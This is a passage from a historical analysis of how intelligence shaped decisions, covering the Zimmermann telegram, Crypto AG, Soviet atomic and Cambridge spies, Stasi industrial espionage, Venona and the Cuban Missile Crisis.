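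Captain Reginald Hall, the head of naval intelligence, kept the Zimmermann telegram secret for several weeks because, if he released it, the Germans would learn that Britain had broken their code and the Americans would learn that Britain was reading their diplomatic cables. *The Secret History of the Zimmermann Telegram* takes this explanation from the historian Thomas Boghardt. Hall solved both problems with a copy that a British agent obtained in Mexico City, where the German ambassador had forwarded the message by commercial telegraph. Britain could pretend that someone had stolen the telegram in Mexico, and the Americans could find their own copy in the telegraph company's files.

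Britain gave the telegram to President Woodrow Wilson on 24 February, and American newspapers printed it on 1 March. Many readers suspected a forgery until Zimmermann admitted sending it. The Western Front Association's *The Zimmermann Telegram* notes that he blamed his embassy in Washington for the leak instead of investigating the code. Hall had used the intelligence publicly without exposing its source, which the Admiralty found much harder to do with Ultra.

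On 6 April, Congress declared war. Kahn, quoted by Oettinger, thought that no other solution of a secret message had ever had such large consequences. Boghardt thinks the telegram mattered little to the decision for war, although it caused an uproar in the press, according to *The Zimmermann Telegram*, a CIA review of his book.

The order of events supports Boghardt's view. Wilson had already broken off relations with Germany over the submarines in early February, three weeks before he saw the telegram. The submarines would have gone on threatening American ships and lives even if Hall had burned the telegram. Its publication may still have hastened the declaration of war or made it more popular, but war coming five weeks later is weak evidence that publication caused it.

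### San Francisco, 1945

Fifty countries met in San Francisco from April to June 1945 to write the United Nations Charter. American codebreakers were reading the messages of many delegations, including the French and several from Latin America. Schlesinger (1995), in *Cryptanalysis for Peacetime*, links this codebreaking to the structure of the UN.

The United States got most of what it wanted, but it is hard to show that decrypts were the reason. It was the richest country in the world and could have wrecked the United Nations by staying out. The American, British and Soviet leaders had also agreed at Yalta in February that each permanent member of the Security Council would have a veto. When smaller states attacked the veto at San Francisco, Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, tore up a copy of the draft to show them what defeating the veto would do to the Charter. It was clear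 without decrypts that the smaller states preferred a flawed organisation to none at all.

The Soviet delegation was the only one that could seriously resist American demands, and the Americans could not yet read Soviet diplomatic messages. To prove that codebreaking shaped the UN Charter, a historian would have to find a clause on which a decrypt changed the American position and that change affected the final text. Without such a clause, the decrypts show only what the American delegation could have known.

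### Crypto AG

During the Cold War the United States made foreign messages easier to read by selling other governments the machines that enciphered them. The machines came from Crypto AG, a Swiss company founded by the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, signed a secret agreement in Munich to run the company together, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020).

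*The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) is based on internal CIA and BND histories of the operation. The CIA and the NSA helped choose the company's staff and sales targets, and rigged its machines so that the agencies could easily break the ciphers. Customers had little chance of noticing, because weak and strong ciphers both turn a message into gibberish. The company sold to more than 120 countries, and at times its machines had encrypted about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

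In September 1978, President Jimmy Carter brought the leaders of Egypt and Israel to Camp David to negotiate peace. The NSA monitored messages between Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Cairo, according to *The intelligence coup of the century*, The News International's reprint of Miller's article. In an interview quoted by a reader of Schneier's *More on Crypto AG* (2020), Miller said the operation gave American officials "an upper hand almost".

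As a mediator, Carter could have used the messages to judge which of Sadat's refusals were final and which proposals Sadat might accept. That would have been valuable in talks that could easily have failed. But the fact that the NSA was listening does not show which terms, if any, would have been different without the intercepts.

In another documented case, American intelligence passed Britain information about Argentina's military during the Falklands War of 1982. Britain recaptured the islands, but it still needed a fleet to act on the information, as the United States did at Midway.

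Reading other governments' messages often helped the United States little when it had no good way to act on them. After Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, decrypted messages showed Carter's government Iran's position in detail, yet the hostages remained captive for 444 days. In 1986 the United States intercepted messages in which Libyan officials congratulated themselves on the bombing of a Berlin disco, but these came too late to save the victims.

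The Americans could follow the assassination campaigns of South America's military dictatorships. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices Without Realizing the CIA Owned* (2020) raises the question of how much US officials therefore knew about atrocities in Argentina and the murder of the Chilean exile Orlando Letelier. If officials did know in advance, they had the information they needed to act but lacked the will.

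The Soviet Union and China were suspicious of the company's links to the West, so they never bought its machines. The CIA learned something about the two countries from other governments' reports of dealing with them, but this was a poor substitute for reading their own messages. Yardley had likewise read Japan's secret messages but not Britain's. A government with good codebreakers usually has good ciphers too, so this kind of access tends to be best against weaker states.

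### How the access ended

Yardley's bureau was in decline long before anyone exposed it. *SRH 149*, a US Navy history, reports that its annual budget fell to $25,000 and its staff to six. In 1929 the new secretary of state, Henry Stimson, cut off its funds, later explaining that gentlemen do not read each other's mail. The bureau closed on 31 October, according to the NSA's *Herbert O. Yardley Collection*. At the London conference a few months later, British officials gave Stimson conclusions they had drawn from decrypts, without telling him their source.

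Yardley needed money, and in 1931 he published *The American Black Chamber*, which became a bestseller in the United States and Japan. He knew that foreign governments would change their codes if they learned of his success, and that his staff would then have to start again. In the book he says the War Department kept his medal citation vague for this reason.

Yardley's book outraged the Japanese, who began replacing their systems, according to the CIA's *Reader of Gentlemen's Mail*, a review of Kahn's biography. Kahn thinks they would have changed their codes anyway, since they were already moving towards machines. He is probably right, because the Japanese navy had used a cipher machine for some of its messages at the London conference, a year before the book came out. A new codebreaking unit that the US Army set up in 1930 later solved Japan's Purple machine. Yardley's book may have made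 that work harder, but it did not permanently end American access to Japanese messages.

The political damage in Japan may have been worse. Ferris argues that the book, together with news of the foreign pressure on Tokyo in 1930, discredited the naval treaties and the liberal politicians who had signed them. He says the London treaty started Japan on the path to the Pacific war. That is a lot of weight to put on the treaty, when the economic depression and the Japanese army's ambitions in China also mattered. But even if the treaty contributed only modestly to the war, the harm to the United States would have far outweighed the gain from bargaining Japan down from 10:7 to 10:6.

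Crypto AG's secret survived several close calls. In 1977 Syrian diplomatic messages became unreadable because a company engineer, Peter Frutiger, had repaired the weakness in Syria's machines without permission. The chief executive fired him, which infuriated the CIA because it would rather have kept him quiet and on the payroll, according to The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century-6*. In 1992 Iran arrested a salesman who did not know his products were rigged, and the case drew a lot of publicity.

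The BND decided the risk of exposure was too great and left in the early 1990s. The CIA bought its share and carried on until 2018, when it sold the company's assets. By then strong encryption was widely available online, and the company mattered much less. Journalists in the United States, Germany and Switzerland revealed the full story in February 2020, when more than a dozen countries were still using the machines.

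## Soviet atomic and political espionage

The Soviet Union's best intelligence on the West came from spies. In the 1940s it had agents in the Manhattan Project, the British Foreign Office, MI5 and MI6. Soviet physicists used the atomic secrets to build a bomb sooner. It is much harder to find a decision that Stalin made differently because of the political secrets.

### What the atomic spies supplied

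By October 1941 Moscow had the British MAUD report on the atomic bomb. John Cairncross, a British civil servant, had passed it to Soviet intelligence in London, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who worked on the British project and moved to Los Alamos in 1944. He explained how the American plutonium bomb worked and supplied a sketch with its main dimensions, according to *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Carnegie Quarterly's summary of Holloway's book. He also described a difficulty with plutonium that Soviet physicists could not have discovered, because they had no plutonium to test.

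Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, also gave information to the Soviet Union. The encyclopedia article *Atomic spies* attributes this to his socialist views and his wish to prevent an American monopoly. David Greenglass, an army machinist there, passed cruder sketches through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reports that historians have since identified a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer. With several sources, Moscow could compare their accounts.

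### How Soviet physicists checked the secrets

Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief, did nothing with the MAUD report. German armies were approaching Moscow, and a bomb that might take three years to build was not urgent. One KGB officer recalled that Beria also feared the enemy was trying to lure the Soviet Union into "huge expenditures of resources and effort" on useless work.

In September 1942, after separate reports of German research, Stalin ordered a small project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge of it, read the MAUD report that autumn and judged that very good physicists had written it. He could tell because Soviet physics was strong. In 1941 his colleagues Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated how much nuclear material a bomb would need, and their unpublished answer was close to the British one.

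Kurchatov could not tell most of his scientists about the stolen documents, so he suggested promising ideas in meetings and let them work out the rest. They admired what they took to be his intuition. This method protected the spies and also tested their reports, because a false report would have failed in the laboratory. The RAF had similarly tested R. V. Jones's claim about German radio beams by sending up an aircraft to look for them. Nobody could test a report about Churchill's or Roosevelt's intentions this way.

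The hydrogen bomb allows a rough comparison of research with and without stolen information. In 1948 Fuchs gave Moscow an outline of an American design, and Soviet leaders set up two groups to study the problem. Zeldovich's group received the intelligence, but Igor Tamm's group, which included Andrei Sakharov, did not. The Soviet Union tested Sakharov's design first, in August 1953. By then the Americans had abandoned the design that Fuchs described and that Zeldovich's group had worked from.

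### Two or three years saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. According to Carnegie Quarterly, the best estimates are that it could have built one without spying by 1951 or 1952, so espionage saved about two or three years. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

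Spies could not supply uranium, however. If designing a bomb takes D years and producing the plutonium takes P years, and both kinds of work go on at once, the bomb is ready after

max(D, P)

years. Suppose P is four, and D is six without spies and two with them. The spies shorten the design work by four years, but they bring the bomb forward by only two, because the designers still have to wait for the plutonium. This simplifies matters, since stolen information also helped with production. Kurchatov's strategy after Hiroshima was to follow the Manhattan Project's route to both plutonium and enriched uranium, as The New York Review of Books explains.

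In August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would get their uranium. A Soviet team in Germany had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on the first experimental reactor. In 1946 the Soviet Union discovered large deposits in its zone of Germany. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working for the atomic project, about half of them in uranium mining and prospecting. Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947, but the project missed that date, partly because his staff had to close the first plutonium reactor for a year.

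Stalin also held back until the Americans had used the bomb. In May 1945, when Moscow already knew a good deal about Los Alamos, Beria and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority. Similarly, when Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, Beria did nothing until President Harry Truman announced the American programme early the next year.

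Stalin might have gained more time by acting on the MAUD report in 1941 than the spies eventually saved him. But the Soviet Union was fighting for survival and could hardly have spared the workers, and Kurchatov doubted that a bomb project made sense during the war.

### What the earlier test changed

Without the spies, the United States would have kept its atomic monopoly for about another two years. The Korean War is the best reason to think a longer monopoly would have changed Stalin's conduct. He refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1949 but approved one in early 1950, a few months after the Soviet test. He might have refused again if the United States had still been the only country with the bomb. But by then the Communists had also won the civil war in China, and American combat troops had left South Korea.

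Stalin had also taken risks without a bomb. In 1948 he blockaded West Berlin, when the Americans had 56 atomic bombs and he had none. Fuchs may have made this easier, because his reports showed Moscow how small the American stockpile was after the war. It contained nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, far too few to defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union. (Fuchs went back to Britain in 1946, so Moscow probably had to estimate the later numbers.)

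A much later study at Sarov, the Soviet equivalent of Los Alamos, concluded that even the roughly 1,000 bombs the Americans had in 1953 would not have won them a war against the Soviet Union. If so, the two or three years the spies saved made less difference to Soviet survival than one might expect. In Holloway's view, the first Soviet atomic test did not make Stalin feel secure either. It alarmed the Americans before the Soviet Union had a significant atomic force.

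### The Cambridge spies

John Cairncross, Kim Philby, Guy Burgess, Donald Maclean and Anthony Blunt had all studied at Cambridge, and Soviet intelligence recruited them in the 1930s. They operated largely independently, according to The National Archives' *Confessions from the Cambridge Five*, and between them they had gained access to every major British security institution by the early 1950s. Philby worked for MI6 (foreign intelligence), Blunt for MI5 (domestic intelligence) and Maclean for the Foreign Office. Cairncross spent part of the war at Bletchley Park. Spartacus Educational's *John Cairncross* cites KGB archives showing that he supplied 5,832 documents between 1941 and 1945, or more than 20 a week.

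The Soviet Union distrusted most of Cairncross's information until 1943. The writer Ben Macintyre explains that the five agents' material was so good, plentiful and consistent that Moscow began to suspect an elaborate British deception. The suspicion had some basis, because Britain was deceiving Germany in the same way, through the Abwehr spies it had caught.

However, a deceiver can't afford to give away too many real secrets, so the flood of accurate documents should have reassured Moscow. Suppose Soviet officers began by thinking that the five were ten times as likely to be British plants as genuine agents. Suppose also that genuine agents had an 80 percent chance of delivering thousands of accurate documents, and plants only a 4 percent chance. By Bayes's rule, the odds that they were plants should then fall from 10 to

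10 × 0.04 / 0.8 = 0.5

This means the five are now twice as likely to be genuine. But Moscow treated the volume of material as a reason for doubt, so the agents could not clear themselves by sending more.

The documents were useful once Soviet commanders believed them. Before the Battle of Kursk in July 1943, Cairncross passed on decrypts about the German air force. Spartacus Educational says the Soviet attack destroyed over 500 enemy aircraft. That figure is probably too high, since air forces usually overcounted the aircraft they destroyed.

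### Yalta, Potsdam and the early Cold War

In February 1945 Stalin met Roosevelt and Churchill at Yalta, in Crimea, to negotiate the post-war settlement. Soviet agents had by then supplied a great deal of confidential British and American correspondence. But in the dispute over Poland, Stalin's main advantage was that the Red Army occupied the country, so even without spies he had good reason to expect the Western leaders to give way. Nor did he need spies to learn that Roosevelt wanted his help against Japan, because Roosevelt asked him for it. In return for agreeing to help, Stalin obtained southern Sakhalin, the Kuril Islands and rights in Manchuria.

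At the Potsdam conference in July, Stalin knew more about the American bomb than Truman realised. Soviet agents had reported that the first test would take place on 10 July, though it took place on 16 July, and Stalin probably saw their report before the conference. When Truman told him about a new weapon of unusual destructive force, Stalin showed little reaction.

It is less clear whether Stalin knew that the Americans planned to drop the bomb on Japan. Carnegie Quarterly stated in 1995 that Fuchs had reported the plan, but Holloway told the Nuclear Museum in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew of it. He thinks Hiroshima shocked Stalin, who then brought his own attack on Japan forward by 48 hours because he feared the war would end before he could claim what Roosevelt had promised him. Stalin had known for years that the Americans were working on the bomb but had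 not understood how much it would matter.

After the war, Stalin expected the United States to threaten him with the atomic bomb. Western officials did discuss using the bomb to pressure Moscow, but they never developed a clear strategy. Maclean, a Soviet spy who worked at the British embassy in Washington until 1948, was well placed to notice this. Stalin nevertheless told his colleagues that if the West thought it could intimidate them, it would go on trying. He took a hard line on Germany and Eastern Europe to show that threats would not work, which helped persuade Western governments to form NATO, a military alliance against him.

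These events suggest that the political secrets were of limited use to Stalin, because he interpreted them to fit what he already believed, much as he had in 1941. A reasonable counterargument is that he gained control of Eastern Europe without fighting the West for it, and his agents could have helped him judge how far he could go. If their reports only made him more confident in decisions he already favored, historians would find little trace of that influence in the documents. Decrypts may have given Charles Evans Hughes similar confidence in 1921.

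The Red Army would have held Eastern Europe even if Stalin had had no agents. His agents also did not keep him from misjudging the Western powers when he blockaded Berlin to force them out. The Americans and British supplied the city by air until he lifted the blockade in 1949.

### East German industrial espionage

Economists have measured the value of stolen technology more precisely for East Germany, a Soviet ally. Its security ministry, the Stasi, recruited informants in West German companies and universities and passed their information to state-owned firms. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the Stasi's database, which lists the date, source and subject of each item. They linked 151,627 items to 16 sectors of the East German economy, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020).

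They then studied total factor productivity, meaning the output that the amounts of labour and capital cannot explain. Their working paper, Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017), sets out the method. For each sector they calculated how the gap between West and East German productivity changed over three years. They compared this with the number of items that had arrived in the previous three years, per million euros of output. They allowed for lasting differences between sectors, for events that affected every sector in the same year, for patent applications and for the initial gap. They found that

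change in log productivity gap = −0.049 × items received + other factors

The flow of information typically varied by 1.4 items (one standard deviation), and an increase of that size narrowed the gap by about 7 percent (0.049 × 1.4).

The Stasi might have sent its informants to sectors that were about to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs. The estimated effect based on these departures was even larger. They also compared West Germany with 18 other countries that had received none of the stolen information. Taken together, these countries showed no similar effect.

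The published paper estimates that by the end of the Cold War, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower without the espionage. The working paper's estimate was less than half that, so the size of the effect depends a lot on the method. Even with the espionage, West German industry was 2.9 times as productive as East German industry in 1989, according to the working paper.

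Of the items the Stasi graded, it rated only 2.8 percent "very valuable", but these produced most of the benefit. Espionage helped most in sectors where East Germany was closest to the West German level, presumably because engineers there could make better use of what they received. Soviet physicists had been in a similar position when they read the British and American reports.

Espionage partly displaced East Germany's own research. In the working paper, East German sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, while West German patenting did not change. When Glitz and Meyersson accounted for the extra research East Germany would have done without its spies, the estimated benefit of espionage fell by about a quarter. In remarks quoted by OODA Loop, Meyersson described espionage as "a way to keep up" rather than a way to become a world leader.

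In computing and electronics, the sector the Stasi targeted most, West German productivity rose from 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. The working paper estimates that it would have reached 6.6 times without the spies. Georgia Tech's *Cold War Espionage Paid Off* (2017) notes that the historian Kristie Macrakis has argued that East Germany's industrial espionage ultimately failed. The figures are compatible with her view if success means catching up with the West, but the espionage still looks like good value for money. The last head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch put its annual operating budget at about 30 million East and West German marks combined, and the working paper estimates the benefit in 1988 at about 7.3 billion West German marks.

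East German inventors probably learned something useful from the stolen Western material, so the fall in their patents while they were receiving it does not prove that they lost their skills. *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (Hünermund and Hipp, 2024) traced more than 25,000 of these inventors after 1990, when most of their employers closed or reorganised. Those in fields where espionage had provided more Western knowledge were more likely to go on inventing in reunified Germany.

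### Venona and the loss of the agents

Soviet intelligence lost many of its best agents because of a mistake in its ciphers. Its clerks enciphered telegrams by adding random digits from a pad, a method that is unbreakable if nobody uses the same page twice. In 1942, however, the Soviet Union produced duplicate pages, which allowed American codebreakers to cancel out the random digits, as they had done with JN-25 before Midway. The US Army began this work in 1943 and later named it Venona. By the end of 1946, its codebreakers were reading parts of wartime telegrams about the Manhattan Project.

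Moscow found out about Venona from a spy among the American codebreakers, but it could not take back telegrams that the Americans had already copied.

The decrypts led investigators to Fuchs, who confessed in January 1950. His confession eventually led the FBI to Greenglass and Rosenberg. The decrypts also identified Hall, but he admitted nothing. The FBI had little other evidence against him and did not want to reveal the codebreaking in court, so the government never charged him.

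In 1951 Venona exposed Maclean. Philby was then working in Washington and knew about the investigation, so he and Burgess planned Maclean's escape. King's College London's *How a poorly drafted telegram spelled the decline and fall* explains that Philby misread a telegram and thought Maclean would be interrogated soon after 23 May, although the interrogation was due in June. Burgess and Maclean fled England on 25 May, before Philby could correct the mistake. Until then the British had suspected only Maclean. Because Burgess had gone with him, suspicion fell on Philby and then on Blunt and Cairncross, and within a year none of the five was of any use to Moscow.

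## Reconnaissance and time to decide in the Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962

On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, less than 100 miles from the American coast. He had perhaps two weeks' notice, whereas Stalin had had years of notice of the American atomic bomb. A U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, had photographed the missiles two days earlier, which was almost too late. Kennedy kept the discovery secret for six days while he and his advisers decided what to do, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

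### The September estimate

About 70 ships brought Soviet weapons and construction equipment to Cuba between mid-July and early September. On 19 September the American intelligence agencies approved a joint estimate, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). They concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They judged that putting medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date".

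Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, later defended this reasoning in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He explained that his staff had no direct evidence of missiles, so they looked for indirect signs. The weapons they could identify seemed defensive, and Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises. The staff reasoned that those leaders must know how angry Americans were about Castro and would see that missiles might provoke the invasion they wanted to prevent. Kent wrote that his staff had been unable to believe "that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

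*The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007) finds no sign that anyone tested the assumption about what Moscow understood. Khrushchev also thought he could avoid the danger, because he expected the United States to learn of the missiles only when they were ready to fire, and then not to dare attack. The analysts discounted the plan because it was so risky, which is a version of Handel's paradox.

The appeal to precedent was also weak, because the Soviet Union had briefly stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany in 1959. An American intelligence group had reported a possible deployment there by January 1961, but the report played no part in the September estimate.

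Kent also argued that an analyst who always predicts the worst will either lose his audience or frighten it into a bad decision. He was right, but the agencies could have called the missiles unlikely and still urged the government to keep looking for them.

### Five weeks of restricted flights

Until September, U-2s flew over all of Cuba twice a month. On 29 August one photographed launch sites for the SA-2, the anti-aircraft missile that had brought down an American U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. John McCone, the director of the CIA, thought the Soviets had installed them to keep American cameras away from something. He was right that the Soviets were hiding something, but partly wrong about the purpose of the SA-2s. *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) notes that they were there to protect the nuclear missiles from air attack, and that Khrushchev was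 relying on camouflage to hide the nuclear missiles.

McCone had been raising the possibility of nuclear missiles since 10 August, but Kennedy's advisers distrusted him. He was a conservative Republican in a Democratic administration and had suggested staging a provocation at Guantánamo, the American naval base in Cuba, as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. He then left to get married and was on his honeymoon in France when the government restricted the flights.

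Two incidents elsewhere led to that decision. On 30 August a U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and about ten days later a Taiwanese pilot's U-2 was lost over China. On 10 September the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, met CIA officials to discuss Cuba. Rusk was trying to negotiate over Berlin, and he feared that losing another aircraft would bring condemnation abroad and domestic demands to invade Cuba. At the meeting, the officials replaced one long flight over Cuba with four short ones, two that would stay over international waters and two that would cross only small parts of central and eastern Cuba.

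Weather added to the delay because the CIA cancelled flights whenever forecasters expected more than 25 percent cloud cover. The last of the four flights took place on 7 October, and none of them found missiles. The first missiles had reached a Cuban port on about 9 September, and recognisable equipment was near San Cristóbal, in the west, by 17 or 18 September.

The restrictions on reconnaissance flights came before the September estimate, but the estimate made them harder to lift. The CIA's acting director, Marshall Carter, asked for them to be reconsidered on 20 September, and Rusk easily deflected him. A flight carried an obvious risk, and the agencies had just judged it improbable that there were missiles to find. There was almost nothing to photograph before 19 September, so the missing photographs can hardly explain the estimate itself, though Brenner suggests they do when he uses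 the case to argue against AI forecasting.

McCone counted 3,500 reports of missiles from people in Cuba before the crisis and considered only eight of them reasonably valid in hindsight. The president's intelligence advisory board counted 35 valid reports, or 1 percent. According to Clark (2021), Soviet intelligence deliberately added to the confusion by passing accurate details through Cuban exile groups that it knew American analysts distrusted, and the analysts dismissed those details along with the false reports.

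McCone returned on 24 September. In early October he saw a map of the parts of Cuba that no aircraft had photographed since August, and he objected strongly to the restrictions at a meeting on 4 October chaired by the president's brother, Robert Kennedy. Meanwhile, CIA officers had matched an agent's report of secret work near San Cristóbal with two refugees' sightings of large missiles heading west from Havana. They were so unsure of the CIA's standing that they had the Defense Intelligence Agency request a flight over the area.

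On 9 October President Kennedy approved one short flight over western Cuba. A CIA officer had put the chance of losing the aircraft at one in six. Bad weather and pilot training delayed the flight until the 14th, when Major Richard Heyser took 928 photographs in six minutes, the first of that area in 45 days.

### Proof and a deadline

Photo interpreters identified medium-range missiles on 15 October. The next evening Carter told Kennedy that there were three sites with four launchers each, which could all be operational within two weeks, though one missile might be ready much sooner. The photographs therefore gave Kennedy proof that the missiles existed and a rough deadline for acting against them.

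In the JFK Library's transcript, *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962*, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, insisted that morning that any air strike must come before the missiles were operational, because after that nobody could promise to destroy them before their crews fired. Rusk was less sure that this was the critical point, because a Soviet decision to fire would mean general nuclear war anyway. McNamara replied that they did not know what control the Soviets had over the warheads.

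The time available for a decision was

date the first missiles could fire − date of discovery

Holland thinks that if the Americans had found the missiles a week to ten days later, some would already have been ready to launch. If he is right, they had 7 to 10 days before the first missiles were ready. They would have had 34 to 37 days if a U-2 had photographed San Cristóbal on 18 September, so the delay lost them about three-quarters of the time they could have had.

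Raymond Garthoff, a historian of the crisis, has argued that finding the missiles a week or two earlier in October would have changed nothing. Holland answers that asking about a later discovery is more useful, since the Americans found the missiles barely in time. An earlier discovery could also have helped by giving diplomats more time before construction was far advanced.

The risk of a leak set a second deadline. McNamara expected the news to reach politicians of both parties within about a week, so Kennedy could deliberate in private only until the story leaked or the missiles became ready.

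### From air strike to blockade

On the morning of 16 October Kennedy expected to attack. "We're certainly going to do number one," he said, meaning an air strike on the missile sites. He was undecided only about whether to bomb other targets or invade as well. Vice President Lyndon Johnson also favoured attacking. Rusk wanted to consider warning allies and Khrushchev first, and Robert Kennedy pointed out that a wide air attack would kill a great many people.

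The JFK Library's *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba* records that McNamara reported that evening that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, strongly opposed bombing only the missiles and wanted to destroy aircraft and other military targets too. He also described a course between diplomacy and attack, in which the United States would keep Cuba under open surveillance and use a blockade to keep out further offensive weapons.

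Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs on 19 October. According to *Meeting with the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, their chairman, Maxwell Taylor, told him that their debates had closely followed those among his other advisers. On the 20th, the National Security Council spent the first twenty minutes of its meeting on the photographs, and by the end Kennedy had decided on a blockade. As a last check, on the 21st he asked General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded an air strike, what it could achieve.

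Sweeney said that even a large strike would destroy only 90 to 95 percent of the missiles (Morgan 2023, *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*). The Soviets had sent 36 medium-range missiles, so two to four would have survived, each with a warhead about 70 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. On 22 October Kennedy announced the blockade on television, calling it a quarantine. He kept an air strike and an invasion in reserve.

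Little of this change of mind depended on new intelligence. Taylor had already told Kennedy on the first day that a strike would never destroy every missile. The six days mainly gave the advisers time to think through what they already knew, including that a strike would kill Soviet soldiers and leave little room for diplomacy. But the sociologist David Gibson, whose study of the recordings Morgan describes, found that no one could explain how a blockade alone would remove the missiles already in Cuba. He thinks the advisers adjusted the debate to fit what they knew Kennedy wanted.

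Amy Zegart, a scholar of intelligence, argues in a 2012 Hoover Institution article that Kennedy would have ordered an air strike if he had decided on the first day instead of the seventh. The transcripts support her, although he would still have had some time to reconsider. McNamara said that the forces could attack within hours if necessary, but the plan he presented that evening put the earliest strike on Saturday, October 20.

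Many of Kennedy's advisers recommended an attack, and Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that an AI trained on the doctrine of 1962 might have done the same.

### What Penkovsky's manuals added

Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the CIA and MI6, does not seem to have warned them about the missiles in Cuba. In SPYSCAPE's article *Cuban Missile Crisis*, the CIA historian Ben Fischer says that only a few people at the top in Moscow knew about the deployment. But Penkovsky had supplied the operating manual for the SS-4, the medium-range missile that the Soviets sent to Cuba.

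Sidney Graybeal, a CIA missile analyst, said in an interview on a George Washington University website that the Americans already knew the missiles' range and payload from test sites and the radio signals that missiles sent in flight. They learned from the manuals how long a crew in the field would take to set up, fuel and launch a missile.

Joe Bulik, a CIA officer who worked on the case, went further in an interview published by the National Security Archive, agreeing that officials could not have briefed Kennedy without Penkovsky's material. But the interviewer had put the claim to him in a leading question, and he answered "Yeah, yeah."

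The record of 16 October suggests that Penkovsky's documents played a smaller role. When Bundy asked how they knew what the missiles were, Carter cited "a number of sources", including Ironbark, the code name for those documents, and years of observed test firings. McNamara had spent part of that day trying to prove that these were not medium-range missiles, but his experts could find no other explanation. Carter also said he thought the missiles used solid fuel. They used liquid fuel, so the manuals had not yet settled even the type of fuel.

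Penkovsky's material probably mattered more for estimating when the missiles would be ready to fire than for identifying them. Carter said that a missile of this type was designed to be set up and fired in six hours, a figure that may have come from the manuals. But in another extract at the National Security Archive, Graybeal said it would have been wrong to give Kennedy an exact time, because conditions in Cuba differed from those in the Soviet Union.

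### What Washington did not know

The photographs missed a great deal, and the Americans learned of some of the gaps only decades later.

| | What Washington believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet troops in Cuba | About 4,000 (September estimate) | About 42,000 |
| Tactical nuclear warheads | No serious assessment before the settlement | About 100 |
| Warheads for the medium-range missiles | Probably near the port of Mariel | Stored elsewhere |
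| Intermediate-range missiles | Present in Cuba | Still at sea, and never arrived |
| Soviet submarines near Cuba | No knowledge of nuclear weapons aboard | Four submarines, each with a nuclear torpedo |

The most embarrassing American mistake was about the number of Soviet troops. The September estimate had argued that a missile base would need a "conspicuously larger" number of Soviet personnel. Those personnel were already in Cuba or on their way, but the Soviets kept the soldiers below deck during the day on the voyage, and the Americans did not learn the full total for 25 years.

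The tactical warheads were for short-range weapons that could destroy an invasion force. American aircraft photographed some of the launchers, and on 26 October McCone showed Kennedy a picture of one and noted that it could fire nuclear weapons. No one followed this up. American officials did not learn that the warheads had been there until a Soviet general mentioned them at a conference in Havana in 1992.

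Kennedy repeatedly asked where the warheads for the medium-range missiles were, but the CIA never gave him a definite answer, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III*. He therefore could not have been sure that an air strike would destroy the warheads.

### What an invasion would have met

Kennedy had told the armed forces to be ready to attack on 29 or 30 October. Near Guantánamo, a Soviet unit had three cruise missiles with nuclear warheads, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and was waiting for orders to destroy the base and its 5,000 marines. Elsewhere in Cuba, an invasion force would have met four Soviet infantry regiments supported by tactical nuclear weapons.

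Moscow had kept the authority to use these weapons, but the cruise missile warheads had no locks, so a lieutenant and a few technicians could have launched the missiles without its approval. On 27 October Soviet officers shot down a U-2 over Cuba, although Khrushchev had forbidden it, because they thought an invasion was about to begin. The general in charge of the warheads later wrote that the Soviets were outnumbered ten to one in conventional forces and that only nuclear weapons could have repelled a massive assault.

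Morgan considers nuclear use likely because an invasion could have led to it in several ways. Suppose each of three events had a one in four chance of happening: an attack on Guantánamo, Moscow authorising nuclear weapons against the landing, and a local commander using them without permission. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.75³, or 58 percent. The numbers are invented, and the risks were surely connected, which could lower the total. But even a one in four chance of nuclear use would have been a terrible risk to take unknowingly.

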